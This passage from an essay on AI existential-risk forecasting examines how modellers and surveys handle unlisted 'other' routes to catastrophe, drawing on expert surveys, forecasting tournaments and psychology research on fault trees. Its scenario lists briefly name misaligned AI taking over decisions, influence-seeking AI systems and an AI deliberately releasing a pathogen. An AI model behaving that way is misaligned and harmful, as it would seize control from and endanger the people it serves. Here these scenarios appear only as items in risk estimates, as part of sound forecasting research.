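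The upper bound that Cappelen and colleagues calculate covers only destruction by extremely powerful AI, as they define it. Replying to another critic, they acknowledge that the United States and China might enter a nuclear conflict over AI without ever developing extremely powerful systems. Their calculation counts a technical plateau as survival, so it gives no weight to that war. In the earlier example of a person with even chances, half of all futures contain a technical plateau. If 4% of those futures ended in an existential catastrophe because of an AI race, the true risk from AI would be 8.25%, 2 percentage points above the supposed upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues also exclude futures in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free to run their own lives. A forecaster who wants the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe has to add these other cases.

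### Quantitative models from 2025 and 2026

There is still no agreed way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of risks from AI, describes each published figure as one person's subjective assessment of factors such as timelines, alignment difficulty and potential failure modes. No convention therefore requires modellers to include a residual for routes they do not list, and the newer models vary a good deal in how they treat those routes.

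Growiec and Prettner give an explicit formula. Let *p*₁ be the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within some period, *p*₂ the probability that it then takes over key decisions, and *p*₃ the probability that an AI which has taken over is misaligned. They add a fourth number, *p*₄, for the chance that an AI which starts out aligned cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. Then:

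P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are 50%, the result is 18.75%, a third of which comes from AI that starts out aligned. Growiec and Prettner say this possibility of delayed harm distinguishes their approach from earlier economic work by Charles Jones, who treats the risk as a single event. Anyone using a single-event model would have to add a residual of 6.25 percentage points to cover the delayed cases, or leave them out.

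Growiec and Prettner's formula has no term for catastrophes without a takeover. They state that AI poses no existential risk if advanced AI arrives and doesn't take over. But they also say that their focus on takeover ignores accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk should be considered greater than their analysis allows. They don't estimate how much greater. In one of their illustrations, advanced AI is certain to arrive and takes over in 30% of futures, which leads to a risk of about 20%. The other 70% of futures add nothing to the total. If misuse or accidents caused an existential catastrophe in one in twenty of those futures, the total would be about 23%.

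It is less clear whether the illustrated totals are too low. Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities, so they picked values that roughly reproduce the overall figures attributed to well-known people, such as 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If Amodei's figure already includes misuse, matching it spreads that risk across the steps of a takeover, and adding more for misuse would count it twice. Adding misuse would also count it twice if the formula were fitted to the 10% median that Kauk obtained from language models, because that figure covers every route, including malicious use.

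Other recent work estimates narrower risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Bayesian networks, which represent events as linked variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The networks take AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks as evidence and multiply a series of factors to get the probability that an attack, such as a ransomware operation, succeeds across all its modelled steps. The result includes no allowance for kinds of attack outside the scenarios, and the simplified network cannot represent how success with one tactic changes the odds for another. These limits are acceptable in a model of ransomware, but adding up several such models would not give the total risk from AI-assisted hacking.

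Estimates of how much AI increases the risk along a single route don't need a residual, because there is no total to complete. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work of this kind by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, such as estimating how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI systems raised the share of science undergraduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The same paper mentions another approach that sorts risks into coarse bands spanning orders of magnitude, where an addition on the scale of Carlsmith's would usually leave the band unchanged. If each band covered a factor of ten, and results were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, multiplying a result by 1.3 would move it into the next band only about one time in nine, while doubling it would do so about 30% of the time.

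*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) addresses a different gap, which is that current methods often analyse pathways to harm one at a time, making it hard to model how risks combine and amplify each other. The paper proposes network models that represent several causal chains at once, along with a shared database of documented hazards and pathways. These could move catastrophes caused by unexpected combinations of familiar hazards from the residual onto the list, but would help much less with hazards that nobody has documented.

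The failure-mode analysis that Sienicki and Sienicki published in October 2026 includes gradual disempowerment but gives no numbers for it or anything else. They assign no calibrated scores for how often each failure occurs or how easily people could detect it, and they don't estimate the probability of extinction. They write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as a subtraction, but they stress that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that the gap does not give a probability of an existential outcome.

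Sienicki and Sienicki describe gradual disempowerment in more detail than Barrett and Baum give their "other" branches. They break the route into steps: people hand important decisions to AI systems, human influence erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. A forecaster could put a conditional probability on each step. Their two-way division of existential outcomes is also complete by definition, but Dung's point about complete lists still applies. A forecaster who considered only gradual disempowerment would leave out every other way humanity could lose its future without a visible disaster.

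## An "other" option in an expert survey, and what the question's layout does to it

Carlsmith and Christiano each estimated their residuals alone, whereas Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked other people in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers working on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and give the probability of each of five scenarios. A sixth option covered everything else.

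| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and their eventual failure leaves humans extinct or powerless |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
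| War | Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans that would not otherwise have happened |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war |
| Other scenarios | Anything else |

Clarke and colleagues chose the five named scenarios because people had discussed them most. Christiano had described influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals in an essay the year before. "Other scenarios" still received the highest estimates, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%, compared with medians of 10% to 12.5% and means of 15% to 18% for the named scenarios.

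Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the figures for the named scenarios were similar. Almost all of them (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet each named scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The average distance of an answer from the mean ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the six options. It would be zero if everyone agreed, and about 28 points if respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

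The respondents were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die).

### What went into "other"

Some respondents used comments to describe the scenarios they meant by "other". Most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had received less study than the five on the list. So at least part of the 20% represents routes that respondents had in mind, which partly answers Dung's objection to catch-all categories.

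Another part of the "other" share may come from how the questionnaire defined the outcome. It counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. Read literally, it also includes a nuclear war that a safe, advanced AI system would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. The designers meant to include such wars but didn't say so in the instructions, and one respondent later recalled being unsure whether to count them. Anyone who did count them had to put them under "other". A modeller with a narrower outcome, such as Carlsmith's takeover by power-seeking AI, should therefore expect a smaller "other" share than this survey found.

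Clarke and colleagues also asked people not to estimate any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. That kept out some guesses, but it makes the remaining answers harder to interpret. A respondent who skipped misuse but would have given it 15% might have added those 15 points to "other", raising it from 20% to 35%. People who had never spent an hour on unlisted scenarios may have skipped "other" itself. The remaining answers would then come from the respondents who had thought most about such scenarios, and they probably rate them as more likely than their colleagues do.

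Overlap between the scenarios, which Clarke later acknowledged, could have the opposite effect and lower the probability given to "other". The questionnaire prevented some overlap, for instance by excluding misuse in an AI-driven war from the misuse scenario. But a war during which influence-seeking systems take control fits two of the descriptions. A respondent who counted such futures twice, and then reduced the answers to make them add up to 100%, would have taken part of that reduction from "other".

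The published averages suggest that some respondents skipped questions or gave answers that didn't add up to 100%. Otherwise, the means for the five named scenarios and "other" would total 100%, apart from rounding, but they total somewhere between 100% and 115%. The medians total between 70% and 82.5%, which is less surprising because medians need not add up to 100% even when each person's answers do.

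### From a share to a probability

The 20% is a share of the risk, and many readers will want to know how much risk that is. The conversion takes one multiplication:

P(catastrophe by an unlisted route) = P(catastrophe) × P(unlisted route, given catastrophe)

The same respondents' median estimate of the overall risk was about 10%, or about 5% for the next 50 years, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on the survey's unpublished results. A 20% share for unlisted routes would therefore be 2 percentage points of the overall risk. For the next 50 years it would be 1 point, if their share of the risk is the same over that period.

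These are products of medians, so they have the faults described in the first section, and using means would not fix them. Suppose one respondent puts the overall risk at 30% and assigns 10% of it to "other", while another puts the risk at 2% and assigns 40% of it to "other". Their residuals are 3 points and 0.8 points, which average 1.9. Multiplying their average risk, 16%, by their average share, 25%, gives 4 points. This is too high because the more worried respondent gave "other" the smaller share, and it would be too low if the more worried respondents tended to give "other" larger shares. The remedy is again to calculate each person's residual first.

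The overall estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so a 20% share could be anywhere from 0.02 to 20 percentage points. Disagreement about the overall risk therefore affects the residual's size much more than disagreement about the share does. This is a good reason to publish the share, because readers can apply it to whatever total they believe.

A 20% share is equivalent to multiplying the result for the listed routes by 1.25, provided the model includes all five named scenarios. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to superintelligence, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals, so the result of a model that covers only those three would have to be doubled to include war, misuse and everything else. That is close to Christiano's ratio of 2.1. Using 1.25 for a model of AI takeover alone would leave out most of the risk these researchers assigned to other routes.

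### When branches disappear from a list

A sceptic could say that the survey's format produced the 20%, because people asked to divide 100 points among six options will give every option something. Psychologists have studied this kind of effect since the 1970s, beginning with experiments on how people judge the possible reasons a car won't start.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". They told people that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch. Other groups saw a version without three of the named branches. Failures from those three now belonged under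 "all other problems", so the estimate for that category should have risen by the total the first group had assigned to the three.

It grew by much less. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the averages.

| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full diagram | Where it should have risen to | Where it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
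| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group had rated the battery the most common cause, yet students whose tree left out the battery branch still gave "other" barely a third of the probability it should have received. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that were still listed. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

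The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics' "other" reached about half its proper size, against 30% and 37% for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full diagram and 16 with the shortened one, so the difference could be due to chance.

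"Should" in the table means only that the answers ought to agree with one another. The researchers compared groups of people with each other, not with garage records, so the group with the full diagram may have been wrong too. A long list can make its entries look more important than they are. In the same set of experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two, although the possible faults were the same.

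A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought starting failures of every kind were less likely. If the same is true of AI, a short list of scenarios lowers both numbers in the multiplication above, the share for unlisted routes and the probability of catastrophe.

### Why descriptions matter

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge the probability of a description, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the case for it seems to the person judging. When someone divides probability among several options, the share of option *A* is:

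share of *A* = support for *A* ÷ total support for all the options

Tversky and Koehler add that a broad description usually has less support than its parts combined. For example, "an accident" has less support than "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident". The list reminds people of some cases and makes others more vivid.

An invented example shows how this can affect an "other" option. Suppose that each of five named AI scenarios has 10 units of support in a respondent's mind and "other scenarios" has 12. Then "other" gets 12/62, or 19%. Now suppose the questionnaire's designer lists three more scenarios that "other" used to cover. Each has 6 units of support, and anything still unlisted has 5. The scenarios originally covered by "other" now get 23/73, or 32%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

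In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found an effect of this size among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put "none of the above" at 50% on average. The other half, whose list also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" 69% in total. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. Doctors know appendicitis well, so training offers only limited protection against leaving things out.

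In the same paper, each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, but the average answers added up to 164% because the physicians gave too little weight to the unspecified alternatives. Clarke and colleagues avoided the worst of this error by showing every respondent all their scenarios. If a forecaster instead asks about each route in a separate survey, the total for the listed routes can easily come out too high.

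*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) found that experienced accountants more than doubled the probability they gave a hypothesis about a client when they saw it as four equivalent parts. This is a reason to doubt that adding detail always makes an estimate more accurate. Being reminded of appendicitis probably helped the doctors who saw the longer list, but support theory doesn't imply that the higher of two answers is the right one.

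### The pull towards an even split

People may also spread their probability too evenly. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen argue that someone faced with a list of options starts by giving each an equal share, then adjusts toward what they believe, but not far enough. The starting share is 50% with two options and 16.7% with the six in the AI survey.

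Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, showed it too. Fox and Clemen argue that earlier explanations of the fault-tree result, such as the vividness of the named branches, cannot fully account for their findings. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, lists other groups in which researchers have found that answers depend on how the options are divided, including professional forecasters, lawyers and options traders.

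A question's wording can change people's estimates even when it lists no options. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, reran several experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans. In one, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a candidate's chance of getting a job. Some read a question that suggested two outcomes, success or failure, while others read one that brought to mind ten competing candidates. The median estimated probability of failure was 30% with the first wording and 50% with the second. Most of the experiments replicated, though usually with weaker effects, but two about the stock market did not. One of those asked people to choose a bet instead of stating a probability.

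However, even splitting cannot fully explain the car results. The full diagram had seven options, so an even split would give the three removed branches and "all other problems" 57% in total. The shortened diagram had four options, so an even split would give "all other problems" 25%, a gap of 32 points. The students showed gaps of 33 and 38 points, although they were plainly not splitting evenly, since they gave the battery 43% on a diagram with four options. They must have forgotten about the missing branches, or given them too little weight, as well as leaning towards an even split.

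In the AI survey, the two errors can push the answer for "other" in opposite directions. Forgetting unlisted routes makes the share given to "other" too small. The pull towards an even split raises that share for respondents who believe the unlisted routes make up less than 16.7% of the risk, and lowers it for those who believe they make up more.

### How much of the 20% the layout could produce

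If the respondents had known nothing and split their points evenly, every option would have received 16.7%. That is most of the 20% median for "other", but the median for each named scenario was below 16.7%. Individual answers were even further from an even split, with many scenarios given 10% or less.

With a simple model of the pull, we can put a limit on it. The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats an answer as a weighted average of an equal share and a term for what the person believes. For six options:

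answer = *w* × 16.7% + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *w* is the weight on the even split. A belief can't be lower than zero, so nobody can give an answer below *w* × 16.7%. In the survey, 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. For these people, *w* can be at most 30%, if it is the same for all six of their answers. The even split then added at most 5 points to their answer for "other", so a respondent who was certain that the five named scenarios covered everything would have written at most 5%. The format alone therefore doesn't explain an answer of 20%.

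The model can also be used to correct the answers for this pull. At the maximum weight of 30%, an answer of 20% corresponds to a belief of 21.4%, and an answer of 25% to a belief of 28.6%. The corrected figures are slightly higher because both answers are above the even split, so the pull lowered them.

Suleymanov models the pull differently, and his formula can reverse this conclusion. The person starts from the underlying beliefs, raises each one to a power λ, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

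answer for option *i* = belief in *i*^λ ÷ sum of belief in *j*^λ over all options *j*

If λ is 1, people report exactly what they believe, and if it is 0, they split their probability evenly across the options. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that people in effect report the square roots of their beliefs. An analyst can undo this by squaring the answers and rescaling them. The table does this for two imaginary respondents who both answer 20% for "other".

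| Answers for the five named scenarios | Answer for "other" | Belief, weighted-average model (*w* = 30%) | Belief, power model (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% each | 20% | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| 60%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 20% | 21.4% | 9.8% |

The models' results match for the first respondent but differ for the second, who strongly favours one named scenario. In the power model, this person reported less than they believed for the favourite and more than they believed for everything else, including "other". Many real respondents were opinionated, so the second row can't be dismissed as a rare case. The layout could account for up to half of such a person's 20% for "other" if the pull is as strong as my choice of λ assumes; at λ = 0.7, the belief would be 15.7%.

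Suleymanov fitted his model to answers about coin flips and found that the strength of the pull varied between sets of options, so a value of λ from another experiment can't be assumed to apply here. *w* and λ probably also vary from person to person. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models judgement as drawing a small number of mental samples, predicts a stronger pull for people who know less. The AI researchers knew far more about their subject than most people, but their median confidence was 2 out of 6, which hardly suggests firm beliefs.

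The fault-tree result suggests that 20% is too low. If the researchers underestimated "other" as much as the mechanics did, who gave it about half its proper share, the figure should have been about 40%. But Fischhoff and colleagues removed large and familiar causes, such as a dead battery. Clarke and colleagues kept the most prominent scenarios on the list, so their respondents had less to overlook. The researchers also seem to have taken the incompleteness of their list more seriously. They gave "other" more than an equal share, while students and mechanics gave it less than an equal share on every version of the diagram.

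A range of 10% to 40% for the share is therefore more defensible than 20% alone. Multiplying it by the respondents' median overall risk of 10% gives a residual of 1 to 4 percentage points. The low end comes from the power model, and the high end assumes that AI researchers respond like mechanics shown a diagram with half its branches removed. Neither comes from an experiment on AI risk, and the range doesn't account for the skipped questions or the broad definition of the outcome.

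### Asking in more than one way

Survey designers could measure these effects directly instead of relying on studies about cars and coins. The cheapest method is to randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question.

One version would keep the six options. Another would describe the same five scenarios but ask only how likely it is that the catastrophe came about through any of them or through none of them. Some designers might prefer to use only the second version, since it makes people think about the residual before they get absorbed in the list. But an even split would then give the residual 50% instead of 16.7%, which could badly inflate a small residual. The table uses the weighted-average model with a weight of 30%, and the last column assumes the designer has divided the five named scenarios into ten without adding anything new.

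| Belief about unlisted routes | Answer with 2 options | Answer with 6 options | Answer with 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 22.0% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 33.0% | 30.7% |

In every row, the two-option and six-option versions differ by 10 points. In this model, the gap is always a third of the weight on the even split, whatever people believe. So the designer can triple the gap between the two average answers to get the weight, then work back to the average belief. For example, if "other" averages 29% with two options and 19% with six, the weight is 30% and the average belief is 20%. Suleymanov similarly recovers people's beliefs from questions with two options, then tests them against the answers to questions with more.

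Checking whether the answers to the two-option version add up to 100% wouldn't show whether they are accurate. A pull towards 50% raises the smaller answer by as much as it lowers the larger one, so the total would be about 100% even if both answers were badly off. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of a group of 149 medical students for the probability that a patient would survive a hospital stay, and the other half for the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, and their total of 99% doesn't rule out such a pull.

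A third version could leave out two of the named scenarios, say war and misuse, to measure forgetting. War, misuse and "other" are half of the options in the full version, and "other" is a quarter of them in the shortened one. If the even split has a weight of 30%, it should make the total for those three options 7.5 points higher than the answer for "other" on the shorter list. If the actual gap were 15 points, the remaining 7.5 would suggest that people had forgotten about war and misuse when they weren't listed.

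All this takes more people than the 75 Clarke and colleagues surveyed. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a designer would need about 70 respondents for each version to make a 10-point gap three times its standard error. Giving every version to everyone would take fewer respondents, but people remember their earlier answers, which can affect their later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) studied this carry-over along with the effect of how the options are divided. It found that biases persisted even with careful questionnaire design, and recommends using a statistical model to suggest corrections afterwards.

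Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail. In an AI survey, respondents could write down their unlisted scenarios before giving any numbers, then give one probability for those scenarios and another for scenarios they couldn't describe. This would separate the probability they assign to specific unlisted scenarios from the probability that reflects only doubt about the list, which isn't possible with the 2020 figures. Unpacking the unlisted routes this way would probably raise their total probability, so the designer should also give some respondents the ordinary "other" option for comparison.

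Comparisons over time need similar care. The 20% belongs to a list from 2020, and researchers have since described some routes in much more detail, such as the gradual disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki break into steps. A new survey might list several of these and find a lower figure for "other". On the car diagrams, though, restoring three branches that the students had given 39% in total lowered "other" by only about 6 points, and the rest came from the other named branches. A longer list could likewise make superintelligence or war look less likely than in 2020, and barely change "other", even if nobody in the field had changed their mind.

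## Inferring the residual by subtracting listed risks from a total

A researcher who distrusts the "other" option can instead ask for the total risk and each listed risk in separate questions, then subtract the listed risks from the total. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, produced figures that allow this. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years, and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk.

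Participants went through four stages, first making forecasts alone and then discussing them in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-range questions FRI rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

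The forecasts covered extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, notes that participants answered a separate question about the total for each outcome, so the total is not a sum of the individual risks.

The table subtracts the median for each listed cause from the median total. The superforecasters' figures come from Hadshar. The experts' totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover all the experts, but the experts' figures for each cause come only from specialists in it. FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the nuclear specialists' medians, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the medians from pathogen specialists.

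| Median by 2100 | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% | 0.55% | 8% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 0.012% | 1.8% | 1.01% | 3.85% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.05% | not included | not included |
| Sum of listed causes | 0.47% | 7.98% | 4.56% | 23.85% |
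| Total, asked separately | 1% | 9.05% | 6% | 20% |
| Leftover | 0.53 points | 1.07 points | 1.44 points | −3.85 points |

Taken at face value, the superforecasters' estimates imply that causes FRI didn't ask about account for over half of the extinction risk but only 12% of the catastrophe risk.

At least one of these two leftovers seems likely to be wrong. If both were right, about half of all catastrophes from unlisted causes would go on to kill nearly everyone (0.53 out of 1.07). The same ratio is 18% for AI, which the superforecasters considered by far the most likely listed cause of extinction, and 2% for nuclear weapons. A less likely explanation for the high ratio is an extinction that takes longer than five years, such as a slow collapse in births, which might never count as a catastrophe under FRI's definition.

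The figures for 2050 are also odd. The superforecasters' median total for extinction by then was 0.3%, while AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes come to 0.04%. FRI gives no pathogen figure for 2050, but it shouldn't exceed the 0.012% for 2100, so unlisted causes account for about 0.25 points, over 80% of the total. They account for only 0.28 points over the following fifty years. Their implied annual risk therefore falls by about a third after 2050, while the risk from AI rises steeply. Anyone who expects the unlisted risks to come from technologies not yet invented should expect their annual risk to rise.

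Subtracting the listed risks from the experts' total for catastrophe leaves a negative number, which no consistent set of beliefs can produce. The whole expert group supplied the total, while about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and 7 biorisk experts supplied the figures for their own subjects. If specialists worry more about their own subject than other experts do, adding their figures overstates what a typical expert believes. Nuclear specialists did give a higher figure for extinction from nuclear weapons, 0.55% compared with 0.19% from experts in other fields, but both groups gave 8% for catastrophe.

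### What else could produce the gap

Williams discusses a similar mismatch within one listed risk, engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.8%. Yet when FRI asked about particular ways such a disaster might start, the two groups gave fairly similar answers, and the experts' median forecast for biological weapons attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways, or that the experts may have had other pathways in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen on purpose. The gap between the total and the listed causes could arise in either way, but it is a residual only if the forecasters had unlisted causes in mind.

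There are good reasons to suspect the first. FRI's scoring rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, which gave them no reason to make their own totals agree with their parts. They also had many questions to cover. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who felt that participants had spread their efforts at persuasion too thinly over 59 questions.

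The sum of the median estimates for each risk generally doesn't equal the median estimate of the total. With answers as skewed as these, subtracting medians usually produces a residual even when the listed risks account for the whole total. The distortion is smaller when the same people give the highest estimates on every question, and FRI found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks.

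The pathogen figures come from surveys FRI ran before and after the main tournament, with no written reasoning. FRI kept these questions out of the tournament because it worried that open discussion of how to kill billions of people with a disease might give someone ideas. By the second survey, the superforecasters had lowered their estimated probability of extinction from pathogens roughly tenfold. Using their earlier answers would reduce the extinction leftover from 0.53 to about 0.4 percentage points.

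The people who answered the later survey may also differ from the rest. The 78 superforecasters who answered it had a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for the full group. Using 0.225% in the subtraction raises the leftover to 0.68 percentage points, although their median total may also have been lower.

Overlap between the listed causes has the opposite effect and makes any residual look smaller than it is. Participants named nuclear weapons and engineered diseases among the means an AI system might use to kill people, so a single disaster could count under two headings. If one percentage point of the superforecasters' 7.98% for catastrophe counts the same futures twice, the listed causes cover only 6.98%, and the leftover nearly doubles to 2.07 points.

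Some of the leftover may also come from listed causes acting together. Suppose a nuclear war kills 6% of humanity and a natural epidemic kills another 6% afterwards. The total includes this catastrophe, but a forecaster who read the questions strictly would leave it out of the estimates for both causes, because neither killed more than 10% on its own. FRI also didn't ask about reactor accidents or dirty bombs, but these omissions can explain almost none of the leftover because its experts did not consider either capable of causing a catastrophe.

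Very unlikely events are also hard to put numbers on. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, admits that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such events. In a public survey alongside the tournament, people put the risk of extinction at around 5% when FRI asked for a percentage, and at about 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. An FRI employee commenting on the announcement thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less. Even so, a leftover of half a percentage point could easily come from people rounding a total to 1%.

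Sampling error alone makes the leftover imprecise. One reader of the announcement pointed out that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median extinction risk is about twice the lower end. If 1% is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the interval runs from 0.7% to 1.4%, and the leftover ranges from 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points even if every listed figure is exactly right.

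### What the individual forecasts add

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, used the individual forecasts to calculate several averages of annual extinction risk from 2023 to 2100. He combined superforecasters and experts and dropped anyone who answered exactly zero. The table adds up his figures for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes, which again exclude pathogens.

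| Type of average | Total annual risk | Three listed causes | Leftover as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0142% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 0.0065% | 52% |
| Mean | 0.165% | 0.149% | 10% |

Ordinary means can be added as long as the same people answer every question, and using them reduces the leftover from half of the risk to a tenth. Putting the zeros back into the means raises it only to 11%. Subtracting the risk from pathogens as well would shrink the leftover further, and would make it negative if the average participant considered pathogens as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

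But the mean depends heavily on a few very worried participants. It is nearly six times the median, and the highest answer corresponds to a 96% chance of extinction by 2100. The 10% therefore mostly reflects how the most pessimistic participants divide their risk among causes, and they attribute most of it to AI. Someone with a total of 0.01% could attribute all of it to unlisted causes and barely affect the mean.

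Subtracting each forecaster's listed risks from their own total, as in the example of Ruth, Omar and Ines, would settle this. Grilo had the data to do so, but he summarized each question separately. His figures show that the choice of average can change the leftover's share of the total fivefold, so "over half" is not a reliable measure of what superforecasters believe about unlisted risks.

### An older survey and a stated residual

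*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) summarizes an informal questionnaire given out at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. The eight listed causes were weapons built with molecular nanotechnology (5%), superintelligent AI (5%), all wars (4%), an engineered pandemic (2%), nuclear war (1%), a nanotechnology accident (0.5%), a natural pandemic (0.05%) and nuclear terrorism (0.03%). These add up to 17.58%, which leaves 1.4 percentage points, or 7% of the 19% total.

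However, "all wars" includes nuclear wars and probably wars fought with nanotechnology. Removing the 1% for nuclear war raises the leftover to 2.4 points. If other items already covered every war that could cause extinction, removing the whole 4% for "all wars" instead would raise the leftover to 5.4 points, or 29% of the total. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could lower the medians for individual causes and raise the leftover further, unless the overall median fell too.

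When invited to add risks that weren't listed, several respondents suggested a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, shortages of resources, or "other risks" that they either specified or called unknowable. Others mentioned asteroids, physics experiments and contamination brought back by space probes. Probability estimates for these risks would have provided a check on the subtraction, but the questionnaire didn't collect them.

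Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) does allow such a check, because it gives a residual as well as a total. Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his estimates of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks. He names the contents of the second category (dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments), so only the first is a residual.

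Ord's remaining estimates are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural risks. Together with the 1 in 50, these add up to 15.7%. Subtracting them from his total of 16.7% leaves 1 percentage point, less than a third of the 3.3% he gives for unforeseen risks.

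Overlap and rounding can explain the difference. If Ord had rounded his total to 1 in 5, the leftover would have been 4.3 percentage points, and at 1 in 7 it would have been minus 1.4. He warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so he almost certainly didn't mean anyone to subtract them this way. His 1 in 30 is the better figure for the residual.

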